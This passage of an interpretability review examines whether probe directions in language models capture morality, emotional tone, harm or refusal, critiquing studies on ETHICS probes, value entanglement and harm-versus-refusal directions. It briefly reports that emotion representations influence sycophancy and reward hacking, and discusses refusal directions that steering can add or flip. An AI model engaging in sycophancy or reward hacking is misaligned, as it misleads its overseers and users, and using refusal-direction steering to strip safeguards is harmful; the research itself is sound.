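Some evidence concerns the models themselves. Earlier work found that truth probes fail on simple negations, which Bajwa and Poesio cite as a reason to test transfer first. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) altered true and false statements with typos, odd word order and machine translation, and retrained the probes on each altered version. In Llama 3.1 8B, true and false statements were easy to separate in their original form but became harder to separate as the text became more unusual. Because the probes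 were retrained, this can't be explained by the old direction no longer separating the statements. The model's separation of true from false therefore seems to depend partly on familiar wording, although the model may also understand garbled text less well.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much wording changes the direction for whether the model is being tested. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, placed identical tasks inside them, and computed a difference-in-means direction for each of the 36 combinations. Two directions computed from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. The average cosine between directions from different wordings was 0.37, even though some of those pairs shared one of their two descriptions. The part common to all 36 directions was 27%, which is roughly the cosine to expect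 between two directions that share neither description.

Reblitz-Richardson's directions for different moral foundations had an average cosine of 0.26. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but rewording a single concept can apparently change its direction about as much as switching to another concept. If this also holds for moral concepts, we would expect directions for the same foundation from two data sets to agree only weakly, as they do.

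Noël also adapted the control task to directions, by randomly swapping the labels within pairs of prompts before averaging. The resulting directions contain no information about testing, yet their scores were 70% to 116% of those published for the real directions. One reason is that the published score takes the best layer and ignores the direction's sign, so a meaningless direction has many chances to score well.

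### Five probes trained on ETHICS

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) probe for moral theories and then report evidence against their own interpretation. They turned the five parts of ETHICS (deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality) into A-or-B questions and trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each part. They trained these probes at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the activation at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on new questions from the same part of ETHICS reached 95% for virtue and 84% for utilitarianism.

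Xu and colleagues next tested each probe on the other four parts, at a layer 65% of the way through the model. In Llama, the deontology probe got 67% of the virtue questions right, while the commonsense probe got 51% of the justice questions right, which is close to chance. They argue that these results rule out a single good–bad dimension, because it would make transfer uniform. The probes also stayed confident when they were wrong, with gaps of more than 0.4 between average confidence and accuracy.

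The last experiment asked whether disagreement between probes predicts unstable answers. If $p_d$ and $p_u$ are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarianism probes, the conflict score is

$$C = |p_d - p_u| \times \min(c_d, c_u), \qquad c = 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

so it is high only if both probes are confident and they disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 and a conflict score of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. Xu and colleagues took scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of this score, had the model answer each one ten times, and measured how much its choice varied. The correlation between conflict and variation was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B.

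These correlations explain 8 to 13% of the variance, and leaving out the middle half of the scenarios inflates them. The Mistral and Llama results rest on 62 scenarios each. The score also may not measure a moral conflict. Each scenario comes from at most one of the two training sets, so at least one probe is always applied to a kind of question it wasn't trained on.

### The failed validations

In further checks reported in the same paper, Xu and colleagues reworded the test scenarios without changing their meaning. They found that the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions were only weakly correlated, and concluded that the probes partly rely on surface features of the ETHICS templates.

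They also steered the models along the probes' directions, which changed how often the models chose A or B but did not improve their ethical accuracy. The prompts may explain why. In the utilitarian questions, the correct label is just the letter of the more pleasant scenario, and the activation is taken when the model is about to answer. A probe can score well by detecting the letter the model is about to give, much as Lu and colleagues' judgement axis may encode the coming answer.

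Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for how difficult the scenarios were. Hard or ambiguous scenarios may make probes disagree more and answers less stable, even if the disagreement and the instability don't affect each other.

| Original claim | After the checks |
|---|---|
| Probes can predict the labels of new questions in the same format | Stands |
| Transfer between the five parts is uneven | Stands as a description of these data sets |
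| Models keep separate subspaces for different ethical theories | Not established, because the probes depend on wording |
| Confident errors show that moral representations are entangled | Not established, because any unfamiliar text can lie far from a probe's boundary |
| Conflict between moral representations makes answers unstable | The correlation stands, but its cause is unknown |

Xu and colleagues still regard the uneven transfer as good evidence of structure, because probes that had learned generic surface cues would transfer uniformly. But each part of ETHICS has its own template, so probes that had learned template-specific cues would transfer unevenly too.

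### Whether uneven transfer excludes a single axis

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) explains that the five parts of ETHICS contain different kinds of questions. Transfer between the parts could therefore be uneven even if a model had exactly one good–bad axis, because that axis would be enough to answer only some of the questions.

| Part | Question | Does a good–bad score answer it? |
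|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Did the narrator do something clearly wrong? | Yes |
| Virtue | Does this character trait fit this behaviour? | No, since "rude" is correct for rude behaviour |
| Deontology | Is this excuse, or this supposed duty, reasonable? | Sometimes |
| Justice | Is this a reasonable ground for unequal treatment or for deserving something? | Sometimes |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant? | Only by comparing two scores |

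In one deontology example, someone asked to walk a dog can reply that the dog went out half an hour ago, or that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The first is a good excuse and the second isn't, but neither reply is morally bad. A probe that had found a good–bad axis would therefore score near chance on such items. Deontology and virtue may transfer better because both require judging whether one statement fits another, which isn't a specifically moral judgment.

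The transferred deontology probe's 67% may be worse than always answering "no". In the original virtue data, only one trait in five fits the scenario, so always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time if Xu and colleagues' test questions have the same proportion.

A probe can also score near chance even when its direction transfers perfectly. Suppose its cut-off is 0, and all the unjust examples project to 3 and all the just ones to 5. The direction ranks every pair correctly, but the probe labels everything "just". With equal numbers of each, it scores 50% with high confidence. Xu and colleagues observed this combination of near-chance accuracy and high confidence. Measuring how well the probe ranks examples, without a fixed cut-off, would distinguish this case from a real failure to transfer. The uneven transfer therefore neither excludes nor supports a single axis. A fair test would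 apply the same question, such as whether an act is wrong, to many kinds of act.

### Replies to the sceptics

The best reply comes from sentence pairs that lack an obvious moral word. Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 pairs that keep the verb constant and change one or two mild words, such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. The pairs are of four types, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the people's roles. A probe trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shares almost none of their changed words, averaged 85% accuracy in OLMo-2 1B, compared with 60% for a word-counting classifier.

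This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the probe memorises particular words. But a language model's word vectors, unlike word counts, contain the information that "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant, so the probe could transfer by detecting the tone of the changed word. The pairs about the target of an act are some evidence against this. Giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is kinder than giving it to a "wealthy" one, although "hungry" is the less pleasant word, and the probe was at least 80% accurate on every held-out type. Reblitz-Richardson left a paraphrase test, which Xu and colleagues' probes failed, to future work.

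Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, provide evidence for both sides. They wrote pairs of phrases that differ morally (comforting or mocking a crying child), in another norm such as manners or prudence, or in something that involves no judgement of conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories checked the pairs. Each phrase appeared with and without the word "morally" after it.

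The sparse autoencoder features that had seemed to represent moral content mostly responded to the word "morally". A phrase about a harvest, followed by "is morally", activated them 70 to 99% as strongly as a moral phrase did. Without "morally", their activation on moral phrases fell to 1 to 33% of its previous level. A researcher who used only prompts ending in "morally" could easily have mistaken them for features of moral content.

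Liga and colleagues got a different result from attention heads. In each of 14 models, they had identified ten heads that influence moral answers. Replacing those heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better phrase when "morally" was present, and 18% when it was absent. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, it removed 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The models evidently rely on more than the cue word. But the same heads mattered just as much for manners and prudence, so this is evidence for general evaluation rather than a separate moral mechanism.

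Liga and colleagues also compared nearly identically worded phrases, such as driving off without fastening "your child's" seatbelt versus "your own". People treat risk to others as a moral matter and risk to oneself as mainly a matter of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral phrase in 90% of 23 such comparisons. Topic and vocabulary can't explain much of this result, though "your child's" is itself a cue that someone else is involved.

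Successful steering, another common reply, is weaker evidence than it seems because a direction can change a model's answers without representing the concept being studied. Marks and Tegmark's direction separating likely from unlikely text changed truth judgements though it didn't represent truth, and Xu and colleagues' directions changed which letter the model chose without improving its verdict.

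### Checks for a moral probe

These results suggest what a probe should pass before anyone interprets its direction as a moral concept:

1. It beats simple baselines on the same test set, including the most common answer, word counts, and an average of the model's own word vectors.
2. It still works when the training data leave out whole verbs, sentence templates and sources that appear in the test data.
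3. It is much more accurate on the real labels than on random labels attached to verbs or templates.
4. It gives a text and its paraphrase nearly the same score.
5. It handles texts whose tone and moral status differ, such as a question about how to kill a computer process or a politely worded fraud. It also handles negations, and questions where "yes" condemns the act.
6. Directions for one concept, computed from separate data sets with different comparison texts, agree better with each other than with directions for other concepts.
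7. It transfers to other data sets that ask the same question, on a measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off.
8. Moving activations along its direction changes the moral verdict, whichever letter or word expresses it, and does so more than random directions or directions from shuffled labels.

The first five checks address wording, and a probe that fails any of them may not be detecting moral content. The sixth matters most for claims about angles, because a direction that changes with the data set has no stable angle to any other direction. A probe that fails only the last check detects moral information that the model may not use.

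## Is the shared part moral or emotional?

Acts that people consider wrong are usually also unpleasant to read about. "She betrayed the woman" describes a broken loyalty, but it also describes someone getting hurt, so a direction that separates it from "She greeted the woman" may mostly measure unpleasantness. The overlap between the directions for the moral foundations, whose average cosine is 0.26, could then come from the sentiment they all contain. A monitor that detected unpleasantness instead of wrongdoing would flag obituaries and miss a fraud described in cheerful language.

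### Moral value leaks into grammar and price

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral goodness separate from two other kinds of goodness, correct grammar and high price. They started with 17 acts, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They wrote four versions of each act with increasingly many grammatical errors, making 68 sentences. They made a second set of 68 by adding an irrelevant object to each act at four price levels. For example, the narrator donates a kidney and notices the nurse's watch, which ranges from a cheap Casio to a Patek Philippe.

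People easily told these apart. One group rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, with 41 raters per sentence, and their ratings correlated at only 0.05. In the second set, moral ratings and retail prices also correlated at 0.05.

Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, it gave −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence with a grammatical error, about paying for clean water projects with "my retirement saving".

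Morality influenced the model's grammar ratings much more than grammar influenced its moral ratings. The model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at only 0.06 with people's grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.72 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.45 with people's moral ratings. Price ratings followed the same pattern, and in several models they were more closely related to the act than to the object.

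| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Large closed models mostly don't show the grammar effect, though the older GPT-3.5, which is also closed, shows it strongly. Kimi K2.5 has open weights and shows neither effect. The number of parameters had almost no correlation with either effect, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

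The models may simply rate anything unusual lower, since immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both rare. To test this, Cho and colleagues picked sentences that were equally predictable to Qwen2.5 7B at every level of grammaticality, and the correlation was still 0.40. The price results have another weakness. The prompt asked models to "rate the sentence" in terms of the object's value, from −10 for nearly worthless to +10 for a million dollars or more. Because half the scale is negative, a weaker model might easily treat it as running from bad to good.

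### Why the leak may go only one way

Cho and colleagues computed difference-in-means vectors inside the models for the three kinds of value, using 48 very good and 48 very bad acts for the moral one. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the test sentences' projections onto the moral and grammatical vectors correlated at 0.75. How moral the act was clearly affected the grammatical projection, but the number of grammatical errors had no significant effect on the moral projection. The projections were also correlated in the base versions of three models, so the overlap doesn't require post-training. Cho and colleagues suspect that it comes from the many uses of words like "good" in ordinary text.

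The one-way leak might suggest that morality has a special status in the model, but a difference in spread would be enough to produce it. Suppose the moral direction $m$ and the grammatical direction $g$ have a cosine of 0.2, and each sentence's activation is $xm + yg$, where $x$ and $y$ vary independently. The two projections are

$$m\cdot h = x + 0.2y, \qquad g\cdot h = 0.2x + y$$

If $x$ has a standard deviation of 10 and $y$ of 2, morality accounts for half the variance of the grammar projection, while grammar accounts for less than 0.2% of the variance of the moral projection. The two projections correlate at 0.73. So a modest, symmetric overlap can look like a strong one-way leak when the sentences differ far more in morality than in grammar. The acts in this experiment range from rescuing a child to mass murder. Repeating it with milder acts would show whether this explains the result.

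The price projections are harder to interpret as a shared sense of "good". In Qwen2.5 7B, their correlation with the moral projections was 0.37 in layer 9 but −0.80 in layer 17, in the middle of the network, where kinder acts tended to project toward the cheap end of the price direction. Cho and colleagues derived that direction from isolated noun phrases, such as "private island" and "paper airplane", and it may measure something quite different in full sentences about people.

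### Flipping the moral direction

To test whether the moral direction causes the leak, Cho and colleagues intervened on it while Qwen2.5 7B rated prices. Intervening at the best layer raised the correlation between the model's ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Intervening in the middle layers also improved grammar ratings. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as animal size, did not change consistently.

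They call the intervention "double ablation", but it doesn't remove anything. With $u$ as the moral direction,

$$h' = h - \alpha(u\cdot h)u, \qquad u\cdot h' = (1-\alpha)(u\cdot h)$$

Ordinary ablation sets $\alpha = 1$, which makes the projection zero. Double ablation sets $\alpha = 2$, which reverses the projection's sign and keeps its size. If a good act projects to 4 and a bad one to 2, double ablation moves them to −4 and −2. They are still 2 apart, but their order is reversed and both now fall outside the original range. Cho and colleagues chose double ablation because ordinary ablation gave unreliable results in their validation tests.

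The improvement in price ratings after a flip suggests that the flipped part cancels a leak that reaches the output by other routes. Suppose a model's price rating is $p + (a+b)x$, where $p$ is its estimate of the price, $x$ is the goodness of the act, $a$ is the leak through the moral direction and $b$ is the leak by other routes. Ordinary ablation leaves $p + bx$, and double ablation leaves $p + (b-a)x$. If the whole leak went through the moral direction, $b$ would be 0 and flipping would turn an error of $ax$ into one of $-ax$. The ratings would be as far off as before, but bad acts would now raise the price.

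The moral ratings support this. Flipping the direction in the middle layers reduced their correlation with published human ratings from 0.92 to 0.68. If the direction had carried all the moral information, the correlation would have become negative. The experiment is good evidence that the direction influences price ratings, but it doesn't show that price ratings improve when moral information is absent.

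It also doesn't show that the information is moral. The acts that define the direction are heroic rescues and atrocities, which differ greatly in how pleasant they are to read about. Cho and colleagues checked the direction against size, temperature and wetness, but not against sentiment, so a direction that tracks unpleasantness could have produced every result above.

### Valence has more than one direction

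In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also looked for valence directly, starting from emotions. They wrote one short story for each of nine categories, including joy, tenderness, anger, disgust and a neutral baseline, and had language models paraphrase each story 50 times. They then averaged a model's activations for each category and took the first principal component of the nine averages as the valence axis. In Qwen3-4B, a positive film review scored higher on the axis than a negative one 83% of the time, compared with 84% for a classifier trained on 5,000 labelled reviews.

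A further experiment shows that models rely on such an axis when they judge sentiment. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) removed a valence axis at every layer and word position while models classified film reviews. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which dropped to about 50%, or chance. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points on average. But Llama still classified 82% of the reviews correctly without the axis, so it must also have used information about sentiment along other directions.

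Removing a sentiment direction and checking whether a moral probe still works does not reliably separate morality from sentiment. If some information about sentiment survives the removal, as it did in Llama, the probe could still be using that information. The valence axis may also contain some moral information, since stories that evoke anger or disgust often involve someone behaving badly.

Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, computed directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models. Probes using only the projections onto these eight directions identified the sentiment of tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing the space that the directions span lowered the models' own classification accuracy by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than removing a random space did. On film reviews, the extra loss was 0.66 and 0.57 points, which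 was not statistically significant.

The models may still use emotional content despite these small losses, because the removal may have left much of it in place. Khan and colleagues scaled down the removal so that it changed the activations no more than removing a random seven-dimensional space would. A random space that small holds less than 1% of an activation's squared length in these models.

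### Emotion directions also change behaviour

Emotion directions probably affect more than the tone of a model's replies, so researchers may not be able to tell them from moral directions by looking at conduct. In work on a larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). As Khan and colleagues summarise the results, these representations affect the model's preferences, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task instead of doing it properly). Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, suggests why such representations might exist. Training pushes models to act like a character with human-like traits, and they may develop machinery that imitates parts of human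 psychology.

Sycophancy and reward hacking are behaviors that people hope to change with a moral direction. So a supposed moral direction could still be an emotional one, even if steering along it makes a model more honest or less harmful.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, notes that Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether their representations follow valence or topic, and tests this on three small open models. Each prompt presented innocent news in one of three versions, such as getting accepted into a PhD programme, getting rejected from it, or receiving an email about it. In 69 to 85% of cases, the good version moved the model towards words like "congratulations" and the bad version moved it away. This rules out topic as the explanation, though "accepted" and "rejected" have a clear tone themselves. It also shows that models respond to valence when nobody has done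 anything wrong.

Venkatesh also copied activations from the good or bad version into the neutral one, layer by layer. The effect of bad news peaked 14 to 27% of the way through the network, and the effect of good news peaked at 53 to 66%. If this holds up, comparing morality and sentiment at a single layer could miss either the positive or the negative sentiment. The early peak needs checking because bad news should lower the score. If "peak" means the largest increase, the method would pick the layers where bad news matters least.

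### Bad luck and bad conduct

Liga and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. After finding that the attention heads behind moral verdicts matter just as much for manners and prudence, they tested 58 pairs of phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person but nobody's conduct is in question, such as winning or losing a raffle.

When the prompt didn't contain the word "morally", the heads carried the same share of the total effect for luck as for manners, prudence and the other non-moral norms (ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.09). Their share for phrases about things, such as ripe or unripe strawberries, was about a fifth lower. With "morally" in the prompt, their share for luck was about halfway between their shares for the norms and for things. So these heads seem to respond to whether something is good or bad for or about a person, and much less to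 whether anyone acted wrongly.

Liga and colleagues found a similar result for directions, which they computed as difference-in-means vectors between better and worse phrases. Across the 14 models, the cosine similarity between the direction from moral pairs and the direction from other norms ranged from 0.72 to 0.94. Adding the direction from other norms raised the models' evaluations of moral acts, manners and things.

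These cosines are much higher than 0.26, but they measure something different. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral sentences with neutral ones, which captures what each kind of moral content adds. Liga and colleagues compared better phrases with worse ones, which largely cancels out the subject matter and leaves the evaluation.

Liga and colleagues also found a small effect specific to morality. In eight of the smaller models, they removed a direction associated with words such as "morality" and "ethics". This weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2 to 11%, and in seven of the eight models it affected other kinds of phrases less or not at all. Together, the results suggest a large general evaluative component and a small moral one.

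The main score may exaggerate the general part, because it compares the probabilities of words such as "good" and "bad", and "bad" describes losing a raffle as well as doing wrong. Heads that help choose between these words would matter for both luck and wrongdoing, even if the model represents the two separately elsewhere. The models can tell the five standards apart. When a prompt asked what a phrase was "a matter of", they ranked the annotators' choice highest 81 to 92% of the time.

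### Why the non-moral control does not settle it

Reblitz-Richardson's control doesn't rule out sentiment as the shared part of the moral directions. Sentiment was one of six non-moral concepts whose directions had an average cosine of only 0.013. That average includes pairs such as sentiment and tense, but no pair of sentiment and a moral foundation. Sentiment could be at right angles to tense and still make up the entire shared part.

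A simple calculation would narrow this down. Suppose every moral direction has the same cosine $r$ with the sentiment direction, and every pair of moral directions has cosine $c$. Removing sentiment from all of them changes $c$ to

$$c' = \frac{c-r^2}{1-r^2}$$

With $c = 0.26$, the overlap would disappear if $r$ were 0.51 and fall to 0.19 if $r$ were 0.3. Reblitz-Richardson trained the moral and sentiment probes on the same model and layers, so the cosines needed for this calculation would be easy to compute.

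Even these numbers would be hard to interpret. Any remaining overlap could come from sentiment along other directions. If no overlap remained, the removal might also have taken out a moral component, because the moral sentences are also the unpleasant ones. Reblitz-Richardson suggests a better control, which is to test emotional but non-moral concepts with matched neutral sentences. If grief, fear and loneliness also had an average cosine of about 0.26, the moral result would look less specific to morality. Researchers would still have to check that both sets share the same component, because two sets can have the same average cosine among their own directions while pointing in quite different ways.

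### Crossing wrongness with unpleasantness

Separating the two requires texts in which wrongness and unpleasantness vary independently, just as morality and grammar do in Cho and colleagues' sentences.

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | Ana stole a wallet, and its owner walked home in the rain. | Ana stole a wallet and treated her delighted friends to dinner. |
| **Innocent** | Ana lost her wallet and walked home in the rain. | Ana found her wallet and treated her delighted friends to dinner. |

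Let $\mu_{WU}$ be the average activation for wrong and unpleasant texts, and name the other three averages in the same way, with $I$ for innocent and $P$ for pleasant. The effect of wrongness with tone held constant, and the effect of unpleasantness with wrongness held constant, are

$$d_M = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{WU}-\mu_{IU}) + (\mu_{WP}-\mu_{IP})\big]$$

$$d_V = \tfrac12\big[(\mu_{WU}-\mu_{WP}) + (\mu_{IU}-\mu_{IP})\big]$$

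Adding $d_M$ and $d_V$ gives $\mu_{WU}-\mu_{IP}$, the difference between unpleasant wrongs and pleasant innocent acts. A study that compares only these two groups therefore measures the sum of both effects, and no analysis of its data can separate them. If $d_V$ is twice as long as $d_M$ and at right angles to it, the resulting "moral" direction has a cosine of 0.89 with unpleasantness and 0.45 with wrongness. Replacing the pleasant texts with neutral ones roughly halves the contribution of $d_V$.

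The most informative comparison is between the stolen dinner and the lost wallet. A direction for wrongness should score the stolen dinner higher, while a direction for unpleasantness should reverse that order. Because only the order matters, the result wouldn't depend on a probe's cut-off.

To find out what the foundations share, researchers would repeat this for each one (care, fairness, loyalty and the rest), using separate innocent texts, and compute the cosines between the six versions of $d_M$. Cosines well above zero would mean that the foundations share something besides tone, while a drop to about the level of the unrelated concepts would mean that the shared part was emotional. Some of the texts would have to convey the wrongdoing through context instead of a verb like "stole", or the foundations might appear to share a component that only reflects vocabulary.

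Researchers should then intervene on the model. They could estimate several directions of tone from the innocent texts alone, remove them all, and ask the model whether each act was wrong and, separately, whether it was pleasant for the people involved. They should also ask both questions in reversed form, so that "yes" doesn't always mean something good. If the model could still tell which acts were wrong but no longer which were pleasant, it would be using moral information that doesn't depend on tone.

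Liga and colleagues' raffles and Venkatesh's news already provide innocent texts, both happy and unhappy. Texts about cheerful wrongdoing are still missing, and they are the hardest to write because many readers will find a happy thief more unpleasant than a miserable one. Human raters would need to score the feelings within the scene separately from their own reaction. If a direction turned out to follow the reader's disapproval rather than the mood of the scene, it could not be cleanly classified as moral or emotional, because disapproval is both a feeling and a moral judgement.

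## Is recognising harm the same as refusing or condemning?

A model could represent three separate things about a request: that answering it could cause harm, that the model is about to refuse, and that someone has acted wrongly. Disapproval is easy to confuse with refusal because chatbots mostly refuse requests that people would disapprove of. But the three don't always occur together in everyday use. A model may decline to summarise a file because it can't open it, even though the request is harmless. A user who asks whether it was wrong to read a partner's diary wants a moral verdict, and there is nothing to refuse. A question about mixing cleaning products could lead to harm even though nobody has done anything wrong.

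Researchers who look for a harm direction often compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. These two groups differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model will refuse, so the resulting direction could represent either. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that refusal depends on one direction in each of 13 open chat models, and later work often assumed that this direction also represents harm.

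### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Chat software adds a few tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last of the added tokens, just before the reply.

They sorted requests into four kinds by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. They then averaged the activations separately for the harmful requests it refused and the harmless requests it accepted, and checked which average was closer to the activations for the requests it handled wrongly.

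| Request | At the last token of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepts it | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses it | Closer to accepted harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations therefore group by harm at the first position and by whether the model goes on to refuse at the second. The second row is also some evidence that the harm grouping doesn't just reflect vocabulary, because the harmless requests that models refuse tend to sound dangerous.

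The difference in means at the first position gives a harm direction, and the difference at the second gives a refusal direction. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, according to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides. The harm direction also varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction.

### The reply-inversion test

Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the models refuse it, but this doesn't show whether the two directions do different things. A model might refuse because it now treats the request as harmful, or because the added direction triggered a refusal directly.

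Zhao and colleagues separated these possibilities with a question that the model would answer in opposite ways depending on which was true. They told the model that a user wants to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. A model that judges the request harmful should answer "Certainly", while a model with a general push towards refusal should answer "No".

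Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake. Adding the harm direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes the model's judgment of harm, and that the refusal direction produces refusal without changing that judgment.

The first half of this conclusion is stronger than the second, because a push towards refusal words could not have produced "Certainly". When the request was for a bomb, the model answered "Certainly" without steering and "No" with the refusal direction added. If that "No" reflected a judgment, the refusal direction would have made bomb-making seem harmless. More likely, it makes words like "No" more probable whatever the question. In that case, the cake result can't show that the judgment stayed the same, because the answer was already "No". Neutral labels,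 such as A for harmful and B for harmless, would make the test more informative.

A reader of the forum post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately* commented that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. The authors suggested in reply that the refusal direction may be fairly shallow and mostly elicit words of refusal, and that models may have no separate representation of declining.

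The harm result has also replicated only in part. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgments in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it reversed 23% at first, but none when the experiment was repeated with a random direction of matched strength as a control. In that repeat, the harm direction pushed answers slightly towards "safe".

Another way to separate harm from refusal is to study a model that rarely refuses. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) examines Codestral-Mamba-7B, a code-writing model that isn't a transformer and has had little safety training. At the best layer, a linear probe ranked every harmful request above every benign one, and its average performance across all 64 layers was nearly perfect. Yet the model seldom refused, and adding a refusal direction never made it refuse. Small amounts changed nothing,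 and larger ones made the output incoherent. These results clearly show that a model's activations can distinguish harmful requests from benign ones without leading to refusal. They are weaker evidence that the model represents harm itself, because classifiers that only count words also do very well on many collections of harmful requests.

### How the angle changes with depth

The cosine of 0.1 between harm and refusal does not hold for every model and layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. The cosine peaked around layer 12, where the two directions were closely aligned, and was lowest between layers 20 and 28. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that at every layer of a multilingual model, the harm direction is nearly at right angles to the change that accompanies refusal, with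 cosines of at most 0.10. Harm was easiest to detect at layer 9, while this change was about six times as large at layer 18 as at layer 11.

Low cosines could also arise because the two directions come from different tokens. Llorente-Saguer's two harm directions came from different positions at the same layer and were 73 degrees apart. Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. At layer 27, the harm directions from the request and the reply were aligned, and so were the two refusal directions, but harm and refusal were nearly at right angles. Token position alone would not produce this pattern.

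The angle between the two reply directions needs some care, though. Let $H$, $B$ and $R$ be the average activations for harmful replies, benign replies and refusals. The harm direction comes from $H-B$ and the refusal direction from $R-H$, so $H$ appears in both with opposite signs. If the three averages have the same length and are at right angles, then

$$\cos(H-B,\;R-H) = \frac{-\lVert H\rVert^2}{2\lVert H\rVert^2} = -0.5$$

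A cosine near zero is therefore higher than unrelated averages would give, and it may hide some real overlap between harm and refusal.

The reply directions also showed that recognition can come late. For some harmful requests that the model wrongly accepted, the harm signal was weak in the request but strong once the model was writing its answer. This later signal did not stop the reply, and it may simply reflect the harmful text the model was producing.

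### What fine-tuning moves and what it adds

Reblitz-Richardson's study of refusal examines where these directions come from, using 25 saved states of OLMo-3-7B from pretraining and each stage of post-training. It compares the moral subspace built from three moral datasets with the refusal direction, computed just before the reply.

The moral subspace forms early in pretraining. At step 1,000, its cosine similarity to the subspace at the end of pretraining was already 0.869, and this later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, then lowered the similarity to 0.757, a rotation of about 40 degrees. Later stages of post-training barely changed it.

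Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as a single rigid rotation that preserves the model's moral understanding. The evidence that nothing else changed is thin, because the probe for moral content scored 100% at every saved state and so could not have shown an improvement. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo*, found that the directions for all seven kinds of harm they studied shifted together at the same stage, so the rotation isn't specific to morality. They suspect that fine-tuning reorganises the whole activation space. Their harm directions from late in pretraining had only modest effects when added to the finished model, while directions from any post-training stage worked much better. A moral direction from a base model may therefore need to be recomputed for the chat version.

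Refusal has a much weaker precursor. Reblitz-Richardson applied the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests to the base model, and the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction. That is above 0.07, the 95th percentile for comparable random directions, but it means that the two directions share only about 2% of their squared length. Noise can't explain the low figure, since directions computed from separate halves of the prompts had a cosine of 0.99 with each other. The cosine with the refusal direction also stayed flat through the last stage of pretraining, so the precursor was not gradually turning into the refusal direction.

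Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.155 with 0.999, but the second number describes the moral subspace during pretraining only. The fairer comparison is with 0.757, which, like 0.155, covers the step from base model to chat model and corresponds to about 57% of squared length. The gap is still large, but part of it may come from the choice of token. The study computes the moral directions from ordinary text and the refusal direction at a formatting token, whose role the model learns mostly in post-training, so almost any direction at that token might look new.

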